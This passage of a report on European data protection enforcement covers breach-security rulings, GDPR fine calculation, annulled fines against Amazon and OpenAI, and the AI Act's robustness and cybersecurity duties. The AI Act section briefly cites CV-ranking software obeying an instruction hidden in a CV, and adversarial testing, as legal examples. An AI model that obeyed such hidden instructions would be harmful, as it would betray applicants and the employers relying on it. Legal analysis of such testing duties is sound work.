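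To study the principles themselves, researchers would need a change that affected only one of them. If one country's authority announced a maximum storage period for one kind of record and a neighbouring country's did not, researchers could compare deletion dates in both countries before and after. The nearest example so far is SCHUFA's shorter storage of insolvency entries, which concerned one duty and one kind of record and was visible to anyone with an entry. But this was a single company responding to litigation it was likely to lose, so we can infer little from it about the many controllers that nobody has sued.

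## Judging after a breach whether security was "appropriate"

Outsiders rarely learn that a shop collects more data than it needs, but they often hear when someone steals its customer database. The authority then has a date, traces of what the attacker did and usually a forensic report, and it must decide whether the organisation's security was good enough before the attack. Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and the companies that process data for them to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to reach "a level of security appropriate to the risk". The AI Act also uses the word "appropriate" for the robustness of high-risk AI systems, and it requires those systems to withstand attack, so decisions under Article 32 are the closest precedent for applying it.

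Article 32 lists what to take into account: the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. It mentions encryption, restoring data after an incident and regular testing, but requires them only "as appropriate".

### What a breach proves

In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of the national revenue agency and published data about more than six million people. Several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. A Sofia court dismissed her claim, reasoning that hackers had caused the breach and that she had not proved any neglect by the agency. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU how to judge the agency's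 security measures and who bore the burden of proof.

*A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a case note, describes the CJEU's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) as the first judgment specifically on those requirements. The Court held that a breach does not by itself show that the measures were inadequate. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, so some risk may remain. Controllers must also be able to demonstrate that their measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if every successful attack proved that they were not. But a controller cannot escape liability just because criminals carried out the attack. If its own failings made the attack possible, it must pay compensation unless it proves that those failings did not cause the damage.

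National courts have to identify the risks the processing creates, then check whether the measures suited those risks. They must examine what the measures contained, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice, not just how the controller intended to protect the data. The American judges in Edelman's study often skipped this step.

Under the accountability principle, the controller also bears the burden of proof when an individual sues for damages. Otherwise the Bulgarian claimant would have had to show what was wrong with servers she had never seen. The Court held that a judge need not order an expert report in every case, for example if an independent authority has recently reviewed the measures, and must not treat a favourable report as conclusive.

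The judgment settles what a court examines and who has the burden of proof, but not how good the security measures have to be. To decide that, authorities have used published numbers, recognised technical guidance, the organisation's own targets and the practice of similar organisations.

### A published number

In July 2022 the CNIL recommended that passwords have a strength equivalent to 80 bits of entropy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNIL recommendation relating to passwords and other shared secrets*. Entropy measures how many possibilities an attacker has to try. One bit means two possibilities, two bits mean four, and each further bit doubles the number. If a computer picks the password at random, the calculation is:

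entropy = length × log₂(number of available symbols)

Take 12 characters chosen from 26 small letters, 26 capitals, 10 digits and 37 special characters. There are 99 symbols, each worth about 6.63 bits, so the password has 12 × 6.63, or 79.6 bits, which is 80 in round figures. At 80 bits, an attacker who made a trillion guesses per second would need about 38,000 years to try every possibility. The same formula works for other kinds of password:

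| Random password | Available symbols | Length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, digits and special characters | 99 | 12 | 79.6 bits |
| Letters and digits | 62 | 14 | 83.4 bits |
| Words from a fixed list | 7,776 | 7 words | 90.5 bits |
| Letters and digits | 62 | 6 | 35.7 bits |

The CNIL's earlier recommendation, *Délibération no 2017-012 du 19 janvier 2017* (2017), had prescribed the form of the password instead. A password that protected an account on its own needed at least 12 characters, including uppercase and lowercase letters, digits and special characters, as summarised in Lexing Alain Bensoussan Avocats' *Les règles de composition des mots de passe* (2017). That is the first row of the table, so the required strength hardly changed in five years, but a company could now reach it in other ways, such as with a longer password or a random phrase.

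Anyone can check whether a service meets this requirement by opening an account and trying a weak password. In November 2022 the CNIL fined the chat service Discord, partly because it accepted passwords of six letters and digits. *Analyse de la délibération de la CNIL no SAN-2022-020* (Lecroart, 2023) is a commentary on the decision.

The formula only holds for random passwords. "Password2022!" has 13 characters of all four types and would score 86 bits, but attackers try such combinations early. The score also measures only how hard a password is to guess. Even a strong password fails once somebody has stolen it, which is how the attack on British Airways began.

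### Recognised guidance

In June 2018 an attacker entered British Airways' network with the login details of a user at one of its suppliers. The attacker broke out of the restricted remote-access system, found an administrator's password in an unencrypted file, and eventually changed the code of the airline's website so that it also sent customers' card details to a lookalike address, BAways.com. The card theft continued until 5 September, when a third party alerted the airline. The airline estimated that the attack affected about 429,600 people.

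The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), which fined British Airways £20 million, divides the attack into eight steps and identifies measures that could have prevented or limited each one. The ICO relied heavily on published advice to show that the airline should have known of them. For the remote login, it cited the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the American standards institute NIST, the software security group OWASP and its own guidance. It concluded that the airline could have used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, and that a list of permitted internet addresses or a more tightly configured private connection would also have been appropriate.

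The ICO accepted that its guidance and the NCSC's were not "prescriptive requirements". It used such documents as evidence that a risk was well known and that mature, affordable remedies existed. The airline was free to choose among those remedies or to show that something else worked as well.

British Airways objected that the ICO was judging with hindsight, and that nobody knew whether the attacker would have found another way in. After any successful attack, an investigator can name a measure that would have stopped it. The ICO agreed that it must not reason purely with hindsight and that not every breach of security is a breach of the law. It said that it had considered only risks the airline could have foreseen and measures the airline could and should have had in place. Whether the attacker had other options did not matter, because the attack had exposed weaknesses the airline should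 have fixed anyway.

This is convincing for the worst failings, since security specialists had warned against storing passwords in plain text long before 2018. But the method depends on citing sources that predate the attack. For the weakness in the remote-access system, the ICO cited a blog post from April 2019, after the attack, although it also cited a 2016 white paper that describes the same risk. The ICO added that the airline did not have to adopt every measure on its list, and it based its conclusion partly on the failures taken together. Other companies therefore cannot tell from the decision how many of the measures would have been enough.

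Two weeks later the ICO fined the hotel group Marriott £18.4 million. Hunton Privacy Blog's *ICO Fines Marriott International £18.4 Million for Security Breach* (2020) traces the case to a 2014 attack on Starwood, another hotel company. The fine covered only the months after the GDPR began to apply. Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott penalty notice* lists four main failings, including Marriott's failure to properly monitor accounts with special access rights.

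In the Marriott case, the ICO again referred repeatedly to NCSC and NIST standards. Clifford Chance's *Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty* (2020) reports that Marriott had applied the payment card industry's security standard, but the ICO replied that this did not reduce the company's responsibility for the other personal data it held. A standard written to protect card numbers is a poor guide to protecting the passport numbers that hotels also collect.

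### The organisation's own target

The ICO also cited British Airways' own policy as evidence against it. The policy, from October 2017, required multi-factor authentication for all remote access, but 13 of the 243 applications on the gateway lacked it. The airline said it had made an exception based on a risk assessment, but it could not find the document. The ICO inferred from the policy that the airline itself considered the measure appropriate. It left open the possibility that a proper assessment and an adequate alternative could have justified the exception.

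In the case of Capita, an outsourcing company that runs pension schemes and other services for clients, the company's own target was a number. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives the timeline for March 2023:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's device downloads a malicious file |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Capita's software raises a high-priority alert |
| 22 March, 09:00 | Capita's one-hour target for responding passes |
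| 22 March, 12:21 | The attacker uses an administrator account |
| 24 March, 18:07 | Capita isolates the device |
| 29–30 March | The attacker copies the data of about 6.66 million people |
| 31 March | The attacker locks systems with ransomware |

Capita took 58 hours and 7 minutes to isolate the device. By then the attacker had used the administrator account to spread through the network, so isolating one device no longer helped. The ICO found that Capita would probably have prevented the theft if it had responded within an hour, or even within four.

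Capita aimed to respond to 95 per cent of such alerts within an hour, but from November 2022 to March 2023 it managed less than 30 per cent every month. It often had only one analyst on duty per shift. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) lists this understaffing alongside Capita's failure to fix a known weakness across its network. Security tests had found at least three times that attackers could exploit the way its administrator accounts worked.

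Capita argued that the one-hour target was internal, deliberately ambitious and not required by any regulation or contract, so the ICO had exceeded its powers by commenting on it. The ICO answered that it has to assess how an organisation applies its security measures, and that internal targets are part of those measures. Capita later settled, admitted the infringements and agreed not to appeal, so no tribunal has ruled on its objection.

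### What similar organisations do

The ICO did not simply adopt Capita's target. It acknowledged that no published standard sets a time limit, in minutes or hours, for dealing with each kind of alert. The guidance on security alerts uses words such as "quickly", "rapidly" and "timely", which are hardly more precise than "appropriate".

To judge whether Capita's one-hour target was reasonable, the ICO compared it with the targets that 16 other security monitoring services offered on a British government marketplace. For similar alerts, these ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged 68 minutes. Capita's target was therefore ordinary, but its actual response took more than 14 times as long as the longest of those 16 targets.

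How strict the standard is depends on the comparison. Capita was compared with specialists selling security services, and with what they promised rather than what they achieved. That was fair because Capita sold the same kind of service, but it would be harsher on a furniture manufacturer with two IT staff. The ICO refused, however, to apply a lower standard to airlines than to other industries. It looked instead at the data British Airways held and at what could be expected of an organisation of its size.

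### An order too vague to enforce

Authorities also have to tell organisations what to do next, and a standard that works for judging past conduct can be too vague for that. An employee of LabMD, an American cancer-testing laboratory, installed file-sharing software against its rules, exposing a file with data on about 9,300 patients. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered the laboratory to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

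In June 2018 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit set the order aside. According to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, but held that the order was unenforceable because it did not tell the company to stop doing anything specific. The order instead required LabMD to meet what the court called "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", quoted in WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* (2018).

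The court considered what would happen if LabMD disobeyed the order. A judge can punish someone for contempt only on clear and convincing evidence, and WLF (2018), a legal foundation in Washington, explains that the FTC could never meet that standard with a word as vague as "reasonable". Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Reins in the Federal Trade Commission* describes the court's example, in which the FTC complains that LabMD's new programme still falls short. One expert would testify that a reasonable programme needs a particular safeguard, another would disagree, and the order would not help the judge choose between them. Punishing LabMD anyway would deny it due process, because it could not have known what the order required.

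The ruling also cast doubt on the FTC's earlier settlements, which used similar terms, according to Business Law Today's *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*. From 2019 the FTC still required a comprehensive programme but listed what it had to contain, such as yearly staff training, access controls, monitoring for incidents, software updates and encryption. Outside assessors had to give the evidence for their conclusions, and a senior officer had to certify compliance every year. Companies usually accepted these orders in settlements, so judges rarely had to decide whether the new lists were specific enough.

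In the European cases, regulators had several advantages over the FTC. The ICO was imposing fines for past failings, which it had to prove only on the balance of probabilities. It could also point to an actual attack, with a known route through the network. In the EU, the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate. A European authority that orders a company to "bring security into line with Article 32" would have much the same difficulty as the FTC in later showing that the company had disobeyed.

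### How the lines age, and who can game them

None of the four lines is safe from both time and manipulation:

| Source of the line | How it ages | How organisations can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Published number | Faster computers overtake it until the authority raises it | Meet the number and neglect everything else |
| Recognised guidance | Its publishers revise it, so the date of each version matters | Follow the least demanding standard |
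| Own target | It is only as current as the organisation's last review | Set an easy target, or none |
| Similar organisations | It moves with the industry, for better or worse | Promise more than they deliver, or stay lax together |

A published number is the easiest kind of benchmark to update. If attackers become 1,000 times faster, ten more bits restore the old margin, which means two more characters in a password of letters and digits. But a number works only where strength can be calculated, and the quality of a company's monitoring team can't be. Guidance covers far more and lets organisations choose between measures, though it often contains only advice to act promptly, with no time limit. The practice of similar organisations can supply the missing figure, as it did for Capita. However, if a whole industry takes two days to answer its alerts, the comparison makes two days look normal.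 The ICO's refusal to give airlines their own standard helps guard against this.

Holding an organisation to its own target can be unfair. Two payroll companies might each take three hours to isolate an infected laptop, when one has a one-hour target and the other has none. If missing a target were itself a breach of the law, only the more careful company would be punished. Lawyers would soon advise their clients to set loose targets or none. Capita told the ICO that some of its client contracts already contained no response times.

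The decision against Capita mostly avoids this result, because the company would have failed even without a target. Its 58-hour response was far outside the range that other services offered, and the ICO found that a four-hour response would probably have been enough. The three-hour delay at the payroll companies falls within that range, so an authority applying the same reasoning should not penalise either of them for the delay alone.

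A target is better used as evidence of what an organisation knew and thought it could achieve. Capita's records showed month after month that its team was missing the target, so it could hardly claim not to have known. A company that never measures its response times creates no such evidence. Authorities can remove that advantage by treating the lack of measurement as a separate failing, since Article 32 lists regularly testing whether security measures work among the things an organisation may have to do.

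## Turning a finding into a penalty that survives appeal

An authority that has found a breach still has to choose a response and defend it in court. In March 2026, courts annulled two of the best-known GDPR fines, €746 million against Amazon in Luxembourg and €15 million against OpenAI in Italy. The Luxembourg court found that the regulator had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault, and the Rome court held that the Italian regulator no longer had the power to decide the case. Neither court found that the company had complied with the law.

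### From complaint to appeal

A case can begin with a complaint, an inspection, a company's own breach report or a newspaper article. The authority collects documents and tells the organisation what it suspects, so that the organisation can reply. In a purely national case, the authority then decides alone.

Cross-border cases take longer because of Article 60. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the EDPB rules on it, and the final decision must follow that ruling. This can change the outcome substantially. The Irish DPC first proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for not properly explaining how it used people's data. Other authorities objected, the EDPB required a substantially higher fine, as PPC Land recounts, and in 2021 the DPC fined WhatsApp €225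 million.

The organisation can then appeal to a national court. Complainants can go to court too, as Mousse did over the train tickets.

### Choosing between an order and a fine

Article 58 gives every authority the same corrective powers:

| Power | What the authority does |
|---|---|
| Warning | Tells an organisation that a planned use of data is likely to break the law |
| Reprimand | Records that a use of data has broken the law |
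| Order | Requires changes, such as answering a request, erasing data or telling people about a breach |
| Limit or ban | Stops the processing for a time or permanently |
| Suspension of transfers | Stops data from going to a country outside the EU |
| Withdrawal of a certificate | Removes an approval, or has the certification body remove it |
| Fine | Imposes a penalty, alone or together with the other measures |

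An order usually does more than a fine when a practice is still going on, especially if the practice earns more than the fine is likely to cost. A company can pay a fine and carry on, but disobeying an order is a separate breach with a maximum fine of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Italian authority, the Garante, used both against OpenAI. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy, and on 11 April it suspended the ban and ordered changes. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The fine came 19 months after the ban, and the court has since annulled it.

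An order works only if it is specific. A recital of the GDPR requires binding measures to be "clear and unambiguous", and Article 58 lets the authority prescribe how and by when an organisation must comply. If an order tells a company to delete each worker's scanner records after seven days, an inspector can check whether it has done so. If the order only told the company to respect data minimisation, the authority would have the same problem the FTC had with LabMD and be unable to show that the company had disobeyed.

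A fine makes more sense than an order when the practice has ended. Digi had already deleted its forgotten test database by the time the Hungarian authority decided the case, so there was little left to order, but a fine could still warn other companies.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) often works without a finding or a penalty. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes voluntary supervision, separate from formal inquiries, in which officials discuss new products with companies before launch. In June 2024, after such talks, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object and filters on the model's output. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court over X's use of public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

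In the latest case, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, announced that several companies had given up plans to train models on private messages. The companies would have extracted the messages through AI agents that users connect to their email or messaging accounts, probably without the knowledge of the people who write to those users.

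These commitments protected people before the harm occurred, which a fine cannot do. But the DPC did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether each one keeps its promise. A company that broke its promise would also not be disobeying an order under Article 58, so the DPC would have to prove that the training itself was unlawful. The DPC's view that it would be unlawful has not yet been tested on appeal.

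### Calculating the fine

The GDPR sets maximum fines and lists factors to consider, but otherwise requires only that each fine be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022* (2023) set out five steps for calculating a fine. Suppose a retailer with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion has kept all its customers' purchase histories for ten years and cannot explain why.

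1. The authority identifies the infringements. The retailer kept one database in one way, so there is one infringement. If there were several in linked operations, the total could not exceed the maximum for the gravest.
2. It sets a starting amount. Keeping data too long breaches Article 5, for which the maximum is €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. Here that is €40 million. The authority rates the breach as medium, so it starts between 10 and 20 per cent of the maximum, or €4 million to €8 million. It chooses €6 million.
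3. It adjusts this amount for the company's past and present behaviour. The retailer committed a similar breach two years ago, so the authority raises the fine to €7.5 million.
4. It checks that the result is below the maximum of €40 million.
5. It considers whether €7.5 million is effective, proportionate and dissuasive for this retailer, and can still raise or lower it.

The rating in the second step matters most. The table gives the starting amounts for the same retailer, including for a security breach under Article 32, where the maximum is only 2 per cent of turnover:

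| Seriousness | Share of the maximum | Article 5 (maximum €40 million) | Article 32 (maximum €20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 10 per cent | €0 to €4 million | €0 to €2 million |
| Medium | 10 to 20 per cent | €4 million to €8 million | €2 million to €4 million |
| High | 20 to 100 per cent | €8 million to €40 million | €4 million to €20 million |

The authority rates seriousness based on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional or negligent, and the kinds of data involved. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital left 150 employees with access to patient files they no longer needed, and could show 16 instances of staff using that access. The EDPB rates this as medium because health data are sensitive but the hospital had otherwise restricted access strictly. In an example rated high, a telephone company passed on 4 million customers' numbers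 for marketing, against the advice of its own data protection officer.

Smaller companies get a reduction in the second step. In the guidelines' example, a dating app with a turnover of €500,000 sold sensitive data. Its fine would start at €4 million to €20 million, which it could never pay. The authority reduces these amounts to 0.25 per cent of their value, or €10,000 to €50,000. Companies with a turnover above €500 million normally get no reduction, because their maximum fine already rises with their size. If a company belongs to a larger group, the whole group's turnover can count.

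The guidelines give no percentages for the third step. In their examples, a sports club's fine rises by 30 per cent because of an earlier offence, and a car rental company's fine falls by about 13 per cent because it helped its customers, but the EDPB warns authorities not to treat these figures as precedents. A clean record does not reduce a fine, because compliance is the norm.

A company can therefore follow the calculation and challenge a particular step on appeal. If the authority used the wrong turnover, the company can easily show it. Proving that a breach was of medium rather than high seriousness is much harder, although the difference could change the fine by tens of millions of euros.

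### A fine needs fault

The guidelines treat intent and negligence as factors that affect the amount of a fine. Later in 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) that regulators can impose a fine only if the infringement was intentional or negligent.

In June 2017 the Berlin data protection authority inspected Deutsche Wohnen, a property company that held about 163,000 homes through its subsidiaries. The authority found tenants' identity, tax and health insurance data in an electronic archive, and could not establish whether the company needed the data or ever deleted any. It asked the company to delete the documents by the end of the year, but the company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons. In March 2019 the authority inspected again and found that the company had closed the archive but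 not yet moved the data to a new system. That October it fined the company about €14.4 million for intentionally failing to set up regular deletion.

A Berlin court threw out the decision because it read German law as requiring the authority to attribute the offence to a particular person, such as a director. The CJEU disagreed, holding that a company is liable for breaches by anyone who acts on its behalf in the course of its business, even if its management did not know about them. But the authority can impose a fine only if the company broke the law intentionally or negligently. The test is whether the company "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it knew it was breaching the GDPR.

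This is easy to apply to Deutsche Wohnen, which had received a request to delete the data almost a year before the GDPR took effect. It is harder when nobody was sure what the principle required. The CNIL accepted SNCF Connect's compulsory title field in 2021, and the CJEU did not rule against it until January 2025. SNCF Connect could hardly have known before the ruling that the field was unlawful, but it could not claim ignorance afterwards.

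One objection is that the CJEU took its test from competition law, where it had ruled in *Schenker* (2013) that companies could not escape a fine by relying on mistaken advice from a lawyer or on a decision of a national competition authority. But those companies had agreed prices with their competitors, which most managers know to be risky. Asking a customer to tick "Madame" does not look suspicious in the same way. It remains unclear how far a controller can rely on its own data protection authority.

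The fault requirement therefore gives an authority a reason to clarify a principle before it punishes anyone. A guideline, a published decision against a similar company or a letter after an inspection makes it harder for a controller to claim it could not have known. The controller's own documents, such as an impact assessment that identified a risk the company then ignored, can have the same effect. The EDPB lists acting against the data protection officer's advice as a sign of intent, and failing to follow existing policies as a possible sign of negligence.

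The drawback is that the first company to try a doubtful practice may avoid a fine. But the Court required fault only for fines, so an authority can still order a company to stop a practice it honestly believed was lawful, and fine the company if it continues.

Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon over targeted advertising in 2021, more than two years before the *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment. In March 2026 the administrative court largely upheld the regulator's findings on the advertising but annulled the fine because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, the Cross-Border Data Forum reports. The case went back to the regulator, which may still impose a new fine.

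### The OpenAI fine

Italy lost its case against OpenAI for a different reason, and the dates decided it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT without an establishment in the EU |
| 20 March 2023 | A fault shows some users the titles of other people's conversations |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante temporarily bans ChatGPT's processing |
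| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally accuses OpenAI of breaching the GDPR |
| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises the Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 18 March 2026 | The Rome court annuls the decision |
| 28 May 2026 | The court's reasoning becomes public |

The Garante opened its investigation on its own initiative after press reports about the March 2023 fault, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) lists the breaches behind the fine: OpenAI had not reported the fault to the Garante, had not proved that it had a legal basis for training before it began, had an inadequate privacy notice, did not check users' ages and had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. Chiara's account of the decision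 includes the accuracy principle, but the judgment's list does not. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

OpenAI raised ten objections, and the court decided only the one about competence. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so there was no lead authority and every national authority could act. The court had to decide what happened to the Italian case when OpenAI's Irish subsidiary gained recognition while it was under way.

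The Garante had sent Ireland its file on continuing breaches, but argued that it could still punish those that OpenAI had completed before 15 February 2024. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. It added that under the Garante's distinction, judges would have to examine the breaches just to find out which authority could decide the case. Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

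Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, dispute this reading. A lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in its country, so they doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before the company had an establishment there. The duty to report the March 2023 fault, for example, fell due within 72 hours, before the Irish subsidiary existed. If they are right, the judgment took the case from Italy and left no authority able to punish that conduct. They warn that the Chinese company DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately, could stop all those cases by setting up an EU establishment in time. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), is less worried and takes the view that the case has passed to the DPC, which will presumably deal with it.

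The court's test is much easier to check than the Garante's, since anyone can compare the date of recognition with the date of the decision. But a company can also try to get a subsidiary recognised before the decision. The Garante made its formal accusation only 20 days before the DPC recognised the subsidiary, so it had no realistic chance of deciding the case first.

In early June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land. It is unclear whether it did, or what the DPC has done with the files it received. The DPC's December statement does not mention an inquiry into OpenAI. The judgment leaves open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models and whether its privacy notice was good enough.

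### Fines announced and fines collected

European authorities have announced about €7.1 billion in fines since May 2018, according to figures from the firm Alliance Risk that PPC Land reported in June 2026. About €2.8 billion of that has been annulled in court or is still being contested, including €761 million from the Amazon and OpenAI fines. The €2.8 billion is a poor guide to how many fines will eventually be overturned, because it combines lost cases with undecided ones, such as Meta's appeal against its €1.2 billion fine in Ireland.

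noyb calculated that Ireland had collected only 0.6 per cent of the fines it had imposed on major companies. Appeals explain much of this, since a company may not have to pay until they are over. The Rome court, for instance, suspended OpenAI's fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full amount. One final judgment against Meta would raise the Irish percentage sharply.

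Fines are also rare. PPC Land reports that 1.3 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in one. Many of the others presumably ended in a settlement, an order or a finding that nobody had broken the law. Still, the EDPB recognises in its guidelines that deterrence depends on the likelihood of a fine as well as its size. If the retailer in the example assumed a 1.3 per cent chance of receiving the €7.5 million fine, the expected cost would be about €100,000. Its real chance would probably be higher, because authorities are more likely to pursue a large company that has offended before.

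Cases can take many years. The complaint that led to one dispute about Meta dates from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, and in January 2025 the EU's General Court confirmed that the DPC had to investigate it further. Even after an authority has decided, the courts need time:

| Fine | Time from the fine to the ruling | What the ruling did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy | 16 months | Annulled the fine |
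| Amazon warehouses, France | About two years | Reduced the fine |
| Deutsche Wohnen, Germany | Just over four years | Answered questions for the German court, which still had to decide the appeal |
| Amazon advertising, Luxembourg | More than four years | Annulled the fine |

These are prominent cases, so they probably took longer than an ordinary one.

### New deadlines from April 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) lays down common procedural rules for cross-border cases. It came into force on 1 January 2026, but covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, and Matheson notes that purely domestic cases fall outside it. Its main changes are:

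- The lead authority normally has 15 months to submit a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases.
- Authorities can use a simpler procedure for straightforward cases, with a limit of 12 months, and can settle some complaints early.
- The lead authority has to send the others a summary of the key issues at an early stage, so that they can disagree before it has written the whole decision.
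- Authorities share an electronic file on each case.
- Companies have the same right everywhere to reply to preliminary findings.

The regulation also provides for statistics on cross-border enforcement, which should reduce the dependence on figures from campaigners and consultants.

A deadline in months is a checkable obligation for regulators, but it would not have saved the Italian fine. The DPC recognised OpenAI's subsidiary less than 11 months after the Garante's ban, well within the 15-month deadline. The regulation has no article devoted to companies that set up an EU establishment during a case. PPC Land also reported in April 2025 that the original proposal could create about ten different types of procedure and slow enforcement further.

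### Too little money, or the wrong authority?

One explanation for slow enforcement is that authorities lack money and staff. They must handle every complaint, and complaints have become easier to write. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reported in June that the DPC was asking people to submit "something short and to the point". The same officials may also have to investigate some of the world's richest companies, which can afford to contest every step. On this view, governments could speed up enforcement by paying for more investigators, engineers and lawyers.

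The other explanation is that the GDPR gives too many important cases to too few authorities. Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish DPC leads cases that affect hundreds of millions of people elsewhere. Other countries' authorities cannot take over a case they think is moving too slowly. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* adds that differences between national procedures have held up cooperation. noyb accuses the DPC of protecting American companies. It objected in 2025 when Ireland appointed a commissioner who had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, but the delays began long before that appointment.

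National cases allow a rough comparison of the two explanations, because no other authority has to agree to the decision. The Hungarian authority fined Digi eight months after the hacker's report, which suggests an authority with an ordinary budget can be quick when it works alone. The Berlin authority also worked alone but took more than two years to fine Deutsche Wohnen. The court proceedings then took even longer, and neither more inspectors nor a different lead authority would have shortened them.

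A staff shortage alone does not explain the Irish record either. The DPC took X to court and obtained its agreement within about a month, so it can act fast when it prioritizes a case. A formal inquiry that ends in a fine takes far more work, because the decision must satisfy the other authorities and then the courts. Informal talks are therefore attractive to any regulator with limited staff, especially one that leads so many cases at once.

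The two explanations therefore probably reinforce each other. More money might shorten the DPC's queue in Dublin, but it would not have saved the Garante's fine against OpenAI. The new regulation does not change the authorities' budgets or which country leads a case. An understaffed authority could meet the 15-month deadline by investigating less.

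## Writing a test for "appropriate" AI robustness

An AI supervisor, unlike an authority investigating a data breach, will often have to decide whether a system is robust enough before anything has gone wrong, so it needs a test to produce the evidence.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the duty on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must limit the risk that biased outputs distort what it learns next. High-risk systems must also resist attempts by outsiders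 to exploit weaknesses and change how the systems behave, for example by corrupting the training data.

Article 15 leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It requires providers, the companies that put systems on the market, to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested.

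Developers of the largest general-purpose models have had different duties under Article 55 since August 2025. They must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but the article does not mention robustness.

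*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares how the Act and machine-learning researchers use the terms "robustness" and "cybersecurity". Researchers usually treat resistance to attack as one kind of robustness, but the Act puts accidents under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. Under the Act, CV-ranking software has a robustness problem if it misreads a photographed CV and a cybersecurity problem if it obeys an instruction hidden in one. On this reading, Article 55 requires developers to protect their largest models against attackers, but not against noisy or unfamiliar data.

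The required level is also unclear, because "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" suggest different levels of effort. Nolte and colleagues read the second phrase as explaining the first. That makes the duty on accidents stricter than the duty on attacks, where a system need only be "resilient". They think this may be because providers control their own errors better than they control attackers. Even the stricter duty does not require perfection, since Article 9 allows some remaining risk. "Adequate" in Article 55 probably means the same as "appropriate", because the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions use a single word for both.

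Researchers mostly test models, but Article 15 covers the whole system, including the program that extracts text from a CV and the filters around the model. The law also does not define "consistently". Some variation between runs is unavoidable, so a test has to specify how much is acceptable.

### Standards that arrived late

The legislators expected technical standards to fill these gaps. At the European Commission's request, a joint expert committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC drafts the standards. The Commission then checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law, as its *General FAQ* explains, and if so publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then "harmonised", and a system that meets it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume the system complies with the legal requirements the standard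 covers unless they can show otherwise.

This is a stronger effect than an approved code of conduct has under the GDPR, as the SCHUFA case showed. Providers can still comply without following the standards, but then they have to prove that their own solution is good enough.

In late 2026, there was no harmonised standard for robustness or risk management:

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
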